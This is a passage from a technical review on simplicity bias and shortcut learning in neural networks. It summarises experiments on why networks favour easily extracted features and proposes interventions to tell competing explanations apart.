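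This experiment is the best evidence that a representation can bias later learning. The perceptrons had already computed the parity, so the difficulty of computing it can't explain why a linear classifier made little use of it. But the parity also had a sparser code than the single bit, and Lampinen and colleagues did not vary the parity's share of the variance separately. The experiment also tested a classifier trained on a finished network, whereas simplicity bias usually appears while a network learns from scratch.

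### Features available before training

For uneven representations to affect later learning in a network trained from scratch, they would have to exist early on. *What shapes feature representations?* compares untrained and trained image networks, using pictures of single objects. In the untrained networks, a linear decoder recovered colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on labels that two of these properties predicted equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching the order of decoding accuracy before training. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

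The residual networks in that study also favoured colour over shape, but when Lampinen and colleagues trained residual networks to report both properties, shape ended up with the larger share of the variance. A prediction based on the final shares would therefore have been wrong about which property a residual network uses when it has a choice, while a prediction based on the untrained network would have been right. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies used residual networks of different depths, but it suggests that early unevenness matters more than unevenness measured after training.

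However, the order in an untrained network is only weak evidence of a cause. If random units respond strongly to a feature, their incoming weights may also receive a strong gradient for that feature. The hidden layers could then learn it first even if the readout were not biased toward it.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that differed in how well they predicted the label. They trained perceptrons on 32-bit inputs, with half the bits encoding an easy linear feature and the other half a hard parity-like one. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the perceptrons still preferred the easy feature when it matched only 80% of the time. They could learn the hard feature, and relied on it when the easy one was a poor enough predictor.

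In the two-unit layer, a preference like this would be temporary. With the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the easy feature contributes more at first, but the hard feature overtakes it after about 1.2 units of time, and the contributions end at 0.28 for the easy feature and 0.67 for the hard one. In the trained perceptrons, the readout did not have both features available. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. A lasting preference thus requires both a readout that learns strong features faster and something that keeps the hidden layers from building the hard feature. The perceptrons may have memorized the examples on which the easy feature was wrong, since there were only 256 training examples.

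*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a network can extract and use it. For example, a feature is more available if it covers a larger part of a picture. The study varied availability and predictivity independently and found that networks could favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. Its theory predicts that this kind of bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, but not in a linear network. This fits the example with two noisy features, in which the linear readout eventually gives each feature the correct weight.

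### Extractability before fine-tuning

Pretrained language models allow a similar test, because researchers can examine them before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the reliable feature was subject-verb agreement, and the unreliable feature was an opening word such as "often", which usually went with a grammatical sentence in the training data. The researchers varied how many training sentences had only the unreliable feature, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed to reach almost perfect performance.

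They measured how extractable a feature was by the number of bits needed to transmit its values to a receiver that learns to predict them as they arrive. A feature that the receiver learns quickly takes few bits to transmit. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the reliable feature when it was more extractable relative to the unreliable one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another older language model. When the reliable feature was the more extractable one, models adopted it even without counterexamples in the training data.

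BERT and T5 could learn every reliable feature with over 99% accuracy when it was the only one available, so an inability to learn these features does not explain the preference. But training the classifiers used to measure extractability could change all of the model's weights, so the measure reflects how easily the whole model learns a feature. That may depend on much more than the feature's share of the variance in some layer. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown that extractability causes the preference.

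### Networks that ignore half of each picture

Simplicity bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures from the standard datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each picture in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the class.

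They trained four kinds of image network on these pictures, then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling the photographs left accuracy unchanged and the distribution of the networks' output scores practically the same. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

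The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, a linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. On the complex features, the two classes alternated across seven intervals. Perceptrons could learn these features perfectly once Shah and colleagues removed the linear one. With the linear feature present, the perceptrons ignored the complex ones and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had apparently memorized many of the examples that the linear feature could not classify correctly.

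Shah and colleagues also prove that such a bias arises in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units. In their data, the sign of the first input gives the class. The second input is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so it also predicts the class perfectly but has no linear relation to it. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the first input are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, while the weights on the second have barely changed.

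In this proof, the output weights stay fixed at their random starting values and only the hidden weights change. The bias therefore can't come from a readout that learns strong features faster. The hidden weights receive a much stronger gradient from the linear input, which is enough to produce the bias. Uneven activity in the hidden layer develops at the same time and from the same cause, so this case fits the common-cause reading better than the mechanism reading.

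### Blocking the strongest directions

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a perceptron use the photographs. The method assumes that a network's most important features lie along the strongest directions of its weight matrices. Yunis trained a four-layer perceptron on the joined pictures and found the three input directions with the largest singular values in each weight matrix. The next round started with fresh weights and kept the network from using those directions. If the columns of V are the directions collected so far, each gradient G becomes

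G(I − VVᵀ)

and the weights undergo the same projection. Each round adds three more directions to V.

Yunis tested which half of each picture the perceptron relied on by replacing the digit or the photograph with one from the other class and keeping the original label. In early rounds, replacing the digit caused errors on nearly all pictures, while replacing the photograph had no effect. In late rounds, replacing the photograph produced error rates above 70%. Muon did not lead the perceptron to use the photographs, even though it strengthens weaker directions of the update.

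Visualizations of the first layer show that its two strongest directions in the first round were digit detectors. In later rounds, the perceptron relied on finer and finer details of the digits, until so little of the digit signal remained that it began using the photographs. The result is therefore less informative about uneven representation than it first appears. Blocking a direction in the first layer removes that part of the input entirely, and Shah and colleagues had already shown that networks learn a complex feature when the simple one is absent. A perceptron that still received the digits but represented them more weakly would be a closer test of the mechanism reading.

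Yunis also trained linear decoders on the middle layers to tell cars from trucks, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. The decoders were 65.1% accurate for perceptrons from early rounds and 69.3% accurate for those from late rounds. The difference is about the size of the reported uncertainty for the late rounds, so it is weak evidence that the middle layers carried more information about the photographs in later rounds.

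The method did not help much in larger networks. Yunis trained residual networks on ImageNet and used their combined activity to classify a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with the blocking method and 29.8% with ordinary networks that started from different random weights. Yunis suspects that the blocked networks learned the same features again in rearranged form. If so, forcing a network to use new weight directions does not guarantee that it learns new features.

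### Compression and the size of the dataset

Marty and colleagues explain the choice between features without referring to hidden activity. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, one can send a model p and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The expected total cost in bits is

L(p) + N E[−log₂ p(y | x)]

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and the second term is the cost of its remaining uncertainty. An ideal learner chooses the model with the lowest total. With few examples, the description dominates and a simple feature wins. With many, the cost of its errors adds up, and a more predictive feature can repay its longer description.

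Suppose a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty per example, while a complex one takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.5 bits per example, so the learner should switch to it at 2,000 examples. If both features are perfect predictors, as in the joined pictures, the simpler one requires fewer total bits for any amount of data.

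Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to classify each digit as small or large, and could use its shape, its colour or a small watermark at the edge of the picture. With more training data, the networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermark in another. The second switch took more data when there were more watermarks to learn. Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, since a network can use two features at once.

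The account allows for uneven representation as an intermediate step but doesn't require it. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks of the same kind on growing datasets in which only one feature is informative, then adding up the extra loss the networks incur before they have learned it. A feature is simple in this sense if such a network can learn it from few examples, and strong representation in the early layers could be one reason it can. The high correlation shows that the ease of learning each feature separately predicts which one a network will use when it has several, but the correlation would be just as high whatever made the features easy to learn.

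The experiment with classifiers on trained perceptrons is harder to explain by compression. Once a classifier uses the easy feature, adding an equally predictive hard one saves about 0.03 bits per example if each matches the label 60% of the time, 0.21 bits at 90% and 0.06 bits at 99%. A learner that minimizes total description length should therefore be more likely to use the hard feature at 90% than at 60%. Lampinen and colleagues instead found that the preference for the easy feature grew with predictivity, as it would if the two features were learned at different speeds. This comparison is rough because the classifier's description length may also change with predictivity.

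### Noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares perceptrons with small transformers and also reports a large effect of dataset size. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in its own part of the input, and the network had to learn which half. Paren made features less available by adding bits, and less predictive by making the parity match the label less often.

When two such features competed, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive one whenever the dataset had at least 80,000 examples. The transformers needed more training steps as the dataset grew. This agrees with the compression account, in which enough data makes a better but more complex feature worthwhile.

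In a harder task, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both the perceptrons and the transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had trouble using the sixth parity when it had ten or more bits. When the five weaker parities had only two bits each, the trouble began once the sixth had 14 bits. With a fresh batch of examples at every training step, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse.

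More training data could lower the transformers' accuracy even when they had only one feature to learn. When Paren limited training to 10,000 steps, a transformer reached 75.7% accuracy on an 18-bit feature with 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% with 80,000, where it also failed to fit the training data. With 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps, accuracy reached 100%. The cost formula can't account for this difference because it includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps.

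Uneven representation alone doesn't explain it either. Paren measured only the networks' answers, so the experiments don't show how strongly any parity was represented. An untrained transformer probably represents a long parity very weakly, which could help explain why the parity takes so long to learn. But that initial representation is the same whether the transformer is then trained on 8,000 examples or 80,000.

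## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most of the results so far fit more than one explanation of the gap between easy and hard features. For example, networks learn a rare feature late, but the feature also varies less in the data, and either fact could account for its small share. The table lists five interventions for which the explanations predict different outcomes. All five use networks that have a separate output for each feature and compute every feature without error. "Gap" means the difference between two features' shares, calculated from the features' values alone. Each column assumes that a single explanation accounts for the whole gap.

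| Intervention | Coding | Final solution | Learning order | Optimizer | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check instead of training | Gap remains | Gap if small weights are likelier | No gap | No gap | Gap remains |
| SGD, Adam and Muon at matched accuracy | Same gap | Gap follows the size of the weights | Gap follows the delay between features | Smaller gap with Muon | Same gap |
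| Equal learning times | Same gap | Same gap | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Same gap |
| Rescale a hidden direction, then train on | No prediction | Old shares return | New shares stay | Depends on the optimizer | No prediction |
| Equally many input patterns, different learning times | No gap | No gap | Earlier feature leads | No gap | No gap |

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run any of these tests in full. Lampinen and colleagues came closest, in an experiment that trained the hard feature first and counted all its input patterns.

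### Sampling networks without a gradient

Guess and check works only for very small tasks. Suppose the input has three bits, one output is the first bit, and the other is the XOR of the remaining two. A network must get 16 answers right, two for each of the eight inputs. If all combinations of answers were equally likely, finding a correct network would take about 65,000 random draws. Random networks produce some functions more often than others, so the real number will differ, but it is probably manageable. With a three-bit parity, the same estimate is 4.3 billion draws, and with a four-bit parity it is about 2 × 10¹⁹, which rules out direct sampling.

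The comparison group would be networks of the same shape trained with SGD from a standard initialization, since Peleg and Hein showed that badly scaled initial weights can make SGD look no better than guessing. If the sampled networks have the same gap, training isn't needed to produce it. Counting all the input patterns would then help separate the effects of coding from those of architecture. If the sampled networks have no gap, training must cause it.

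A gap could also appear because the random draws favour small weights. One can test this by changing the scale of the weight distribution, but only if the networks have to produce outputs close to the targets. If they only have to predict the right class, the scale may have no effect, as with the guess-and-check image networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to sample much larger networks. Their image networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, and had to fit up to 600 pictures in ten classes. A random walk flips a few weights at a time. It moves from a network with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q to one with accuracies A′ and Q′ with probability

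min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate of how many networks have those accuracies. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which pushes the walk towards rarer ones, including networks that fit every training picture. To measure shares, one could record them for each perfectly fitting network and weight the results by g.

Pakman and colleagues measured only accuracy. They found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, so tests with a handful of examples may exaggerate what SGD contributes. Their binary-weight networks would also be useful for comparing features, because all such networks of a given size have the same sum of squared weights. A preference for a small sum therefore could not explain a difference in features between SGD-trained and randomly sampled networks.

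The test should also cover several widths and depths because, in the theory of Alexander and colleagues, both affect how well guess and check generalizes.

### Matching optimizers

When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks without dropout, they found similar gaps with every optimizer they tried, which suggests that the difference between SGD and Adam does not play a large role. They did not try Muon, which would be a useful test because Dragutinović and colleagues showed that a simplified version of it learns strong and weak features at the same speed in linear networks.

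The networks should start from the same weights and reach the same accuracy and loss on each feature. Matching accuracy alone is not enough, because under a logistic loss the outputs keep growing after every answer is correct. If Muon narrows both the gap and the delay between learning the two features, learning order could be the reason. A narrower gap with an unchanged delay would suggest some other effect of the optimizer, such as less sharing of units between features. Similar gaps in networks with similar weight norms, regardless of optimizer, would support the final-solution explanation.

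### Equalizing learning times

In the two-bit linear network, the common bit is learned faster because its variance is 0.25, while the rare bit's is 0.09. Multiplying the rare bit's loss by 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, makes the network learn both at the same rate. The shares are then 74% and 26% throughout training, the same as their final values without the reweighting. If equal learning times narrowed the gap in a nonlinear network, the linear theory would not account for that effect.

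A larger weight on the parity's loss may not be enough to make the perceptron learn both features at the same time, because it also amplifies the chance patterns that hide the parity's early signal. It would be easier to leave out the single bit's loss until accuracy on the parity starts to rise, then add it with a weight that makes the two losses fall together. This differs from training the hard feature first, which gives the parity a head start.

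Changing the loss weights alters both the strength of the gradients and the timing of learning, so it can't distinguish the effect of learning order from the optimizer's bias toward strong directions. An experiment that only delays the easy feature's loss, then adds it at full strength, would help separate the two. If the delay narrows the gap about as much as the reweighting does, learning order is the more likely cause.

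The weights should also return to normal before anyone measures the shares. For a well-classified example with margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by k gives

k e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k))

The effective margin is therefore smaller by ln k, and the network produces a larger output to compensate. For k = 100 the reduction is about 4.6, which could noticeably raise the feature's hidden activity for reasons unrelated to when the network learned the feature.

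### Rescaling a hidden direction

Braun and colleagues used an invertible matrix Q to change a linear network's hidden code without changing its outputs. The same operation can test whether training prefers particular shares. A rectified layer can absorb a rescaling of individual units but not of an arbitrary direction, so the network needs an extra linear layer just before the output. If u is the direction of length 1 along which the parity moves that layer's activity, the matrix

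Q = I + (s − 1)uuᵀ

stretches that direction by a factor s and leaves the perpendicular ones alone. Suppose the single bit explains 50% of the variance and the parity 5%. Setting s to √10 multiplies the parity's variance by ten, and both features then explain about 34%, if nothing else varies along u.

Whether the new shares last depends on the loss. With squared error and a perfect fit, the gradient is zero, so the new shares would stay even if training had originally favoured the old ones. Weight decay would still change the weights. For one feature that passes through weights a and b, decay at rate κ shrinks the imbalance a² − b² in proportion to e^(−2κt). But if the old shares return only under weight decay, their return shows the effect of an explicit penalty rather than an implicit bias.

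A logistic loss without weight decay is therefore the better test. In a linear network, it keeps both weights growing while a² − b² stays constant, so the imbalance shrinks relative to the weights. If the stretch initially multiplies the feature's hidden variance by ten, then by the time the output has grown tenfold, the variance is only 1.6 times what it would have been without the stretch. If the final-solution explanation is right, the perceptron's shares should also move back toward their old values. If they stay near their new values after comparable growth, the old shares probably depended on the network's history.

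The stretch also makes the loss steeper in some directions, so the learning rate has to be small enough that step size alone could not drive the weights to a flatter solution. Stretching an unrelated direction by the same factor in a second copy of the network would show how much the shares change for reasons unrelated to the parity.

### Two features with equally many patterns

The cleanest way to isolate learning order is to make the two features equivalent in every other respect. A network could learn two four-bit parities, each on its own bits, with the second added only after the network has learned the first. Both have 16 input patterns, are equally common, and have the same role in the architecture. If the first parity still takes up a larger share of the representation after long training on both, learning order must have a lasting effect. Swapping which parity comes first in half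 of the runs would cancel any accidental difference between them. Both should also end with the same loss, since the first has had longer to grow.

This doesn't show whether order matters when difficulty itself causes the delay. To test that, one can compare the parity of three bits with their majority, the value at least two of them share. Both are 1 for four of the eight input patterns. Both explain 1/7 of the variance in a layer with one unit per pattern, and 45% in a layer with one unit per possible sum. But with values coded as ±1, the majority has a covariance of ½ with each bit and the parity has none, so a network should learn the majority much sooner.

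The match isn't perfect, because a network can also compute a majority from a clipped sum without representing the individual patterns, and it may need less weight to do so. A gap between majority and parity would therefore be hard to interpret on its own, but its size could be compared with the gap between the two identical parities.

### Testing whether uneven activity causes later preferences

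Under the feedback reading, a feature's difficulty reduces its later use by giving it a small share. A mediation test would show whether the share is in fact the intermediate step between difficulty and use. The test removes the difference in shares, leaves the difference in difficulty, and checks whether the preference disappears.

One could train a perceptron on both features with an added penalty

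μ(‖d_E‖² − ‖d_H‖²)²

where d_E is the difference between the average activity for the easy feature's two values, d_H is the same difference for the hard feature, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. For two independent features that are each 1 half the time, equal differences mean equal shares. After training, the perceptron stays fixed, and a new classifier learns a label that both features predict equally well. Lampinen and colleagues have already run the version without the penalty, in which the classifiers favoured the easy feature when both were highly predictive.

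Testing a range of penalties would be more informative than testing one. If both features always match the label, the earlier readout calculation predicts that the easy feature will account for 90% of the output when it has nine times the hard feature's variance, 75% when it has three times, and 50% when the variances are equal. The preference should reverse if the hard feature has three times the variance. Results that didn't follow this pattern would suggest that something else matters, such as the parity's sparser code.

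The penalty might change that code too. Rescaling the trained layer with Q avoids this because it leaves the features, the network's outputs and its training history unchanged. Running both versions would show whether the penalty works only through the shares.

The feedback explanation is harder to test in a network that learns from scratch. If either feature is enough to predict a single label, the network may never learn the parity on its own. The penalty would then teach it the parity, because the penalty uses the parity's correct values. A control network should therefore learn the parity through an additional output, without a penalty for uneven shares. The result would support feedback only if the penalized network preferred the easy feature less than the control did.

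### Whitening a finished representation

The nearest existing experiment is in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), which whitened the activities in the last hidden layer of trained networks before fitting a new linear classifier. Whitening rotates and rescales a set of activities so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

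They show why this should matter for a classifier with the largest margin. Let v_k be the weight on the k-th whitened direction and λ_k that direction's original variance. Without whitening, the classifier minimizes

Σ v_k² / λ_k

among all solutions that separate the classes, so using a low-variance direction costs more. In the earlier layer with variances of 9 and 1, the cheapest way to combine two perfect predictors gives them 90% and 10% of the output, the same as the earlier readout calculation. Whitening replaces the sum with Σ v_k², which treats all directions alike.

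In a simulation, the label depended on a reliable feature, while a misleading feature had five times the scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time. An ordinary classifier relied on the misleading feature and used irrelevant inputs to fit the exceptions. A theorem by Holstege and colleagues implies that, with many irrelevant inputs, a whitened classifier's weights approach values at which the reliable feature contributes about 0.97 and the misleading one about 0.02, whatever the misleading feature's scale.

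They then tested photographs of land and water birds, in which the background usually matched the kind of bird. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped with recognizing blond hair in photographs of faces, where gender was the misleading clue. It made no significant difference on pairs of sentences, where the clue was negation words. On the birds, giving each unit a variance of 1 without removing correlations scored about ten points lower than doing nothing, so equalizing variance across units does not have the same effect as equalizing it across directions.

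To check how whitening worked, Holstege and colleagues measured the Rayleigh quotient

wᵀΣw / wᵀw

where w holds the classifier's weights and Σ the covariances of the original activities. A high value means that the classifier relies on high-variance directions. For the two-unit layer, it is 8.2 when the contributions are 90% and 10%, and 1.8 when they are equal. Whitening lowered it on all three datasets, including the sentences, where accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed for the right answer.

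This is good evidence that the variance of a fixed representation affects which directions a new classifier uses. It falls short of the mediation test because the networks hadn't learned the bird and the background equally well, and whitening changes every direction at once. Whitening can also amplify noise, so Holstege and colleagues used a corrected estimate of the covariances.

The mediation test should also calculate the whitening from data in which the features are independent. If the features always agree, the two units in the example vary together along a single direction. Whitening then rescales that direction but can't separate the features, so their contributions stay at 90% and 10%.

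Another approach is to train networks so that all hidden directions have similar variance. Holstege and colleagues cite work by Ghanooni and colleagues, who did this and found that linear classifiers on top generalized better. This is closer to the proposed penalty, though it equalizes directions rather than two chosen features.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, penalized the outputs instead. Gradient starvation is the effect described earlier, in which one feature fits the examples and leaves little gradient for learning another. Spectral decoupling adds

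(λ/2)‖ŷ‖²

to the loss, where ŷ lists the outputs before their conversion to probabilities and λ sets the strength. Very confident answers now cost something. With λ = 0.1, the best output for a single example labelled +1 is about 1.6, whereas the logistic loss alone would keep pushing it upwards. Examples that one feature already classifies correctly can therefore still affect how the network combines its features.

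Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured digits. Colour usually matched the label in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour. Given colour without shape, it did as badly as an ordinary network but was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. On the photographs of faces, the penalty raised accuracy for the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

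These gains may be overstated. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the digit experiment using the test conditions. For the faces, they used a variant that has four settings to tune and pulls the outputs towards chosen values instead of zero. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) describes the same two variants, and in one experiment tunes the more flexible one on the test data.

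Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model with centred inputs, the method's basic penalty is equivalent to whitening the inputs and penalizing the weights. If two features always agree in training, the penalty depends only on the sum of their contributions, so, like whitening, it can't favour an even split between them.

However, we can learn little about hidden shares from spectral decoupling, because the theory assumes a very wide network whose internal features barely change, and the experiments measured only outputs. The theory also may not explain every shortcut. Its derivation of starvation assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to one training example, and *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that a simple linear example of shortcut learning violates this condition.

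### Confounds

Several factors could produce or hide a gap in any of these tests. Unequal accuracy is the most obvious, and matching it only at the end of training may not be enough. With dropout, for example, the gap reversed under some optimizers only at convergence. The main runs should omit dropout, and the gap should be measured at several matched stages of training.

In some networks, differences between image features almost disappeared from one layer to the next. Measuring every layer would show whether an intervention removes a gap or only moves it to another layer. Experiments should report absolute variances as well as each feature's share of the variance, since a share can fall just because other activity grows. The features should also have the same number of possible values and be equally common, unless the experiment is testing the effect of frequency.

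### Apportioning the gap

Testing one cause at a time can mislead when causes act together. In the perceptrons, training the hard feature first and counting its input patterns together closed the gap, but neither did so alone.

A factorial design tests every combination of the changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 45 points normally, 35 if the hard feature comes first, 30 if the measure counts all patterns, and 0 with both changes. Changing the order removes 10 points under the ordinary measure and 30 when all patterns are counted, an average of 20. Counting all patterns removes 15 points in the normal order and 35 when the hard feature comes first, an average of 25. The averages add up to the full 45 points, but the 20-point difference between the two effects of order is just as important because it shows how strongly the causes interact.

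A fuller version could combine three training schedules (both features together, equal learning times, hard feature first) with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), two depths, and weight decay on or off. With ten runs per combination, as in many of the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the 36 combinations would require training 360 small networks. Every measure could be applied to the same runs.

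It would be useful to vary the activation function as well as depth. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that each joined a digit to a photograph, and learned activation functions could steer the networks towards either half. A follow-up could train networks with the same activation functions but a separate output for each half, then measure each half's share of the hidden activity. This would show whether the shares change along with the preference.

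The percentages would apply only to the conditions tested. A wider range of depths, for instance, could make architecture look more important. The full-size experiment also couldn't include guess and check, because finding a network that computes four-bit parity by sampling would take too many draws. Running the same combinations on the three-bit XOR task would allow a direct comparison between trained and sampled networks.
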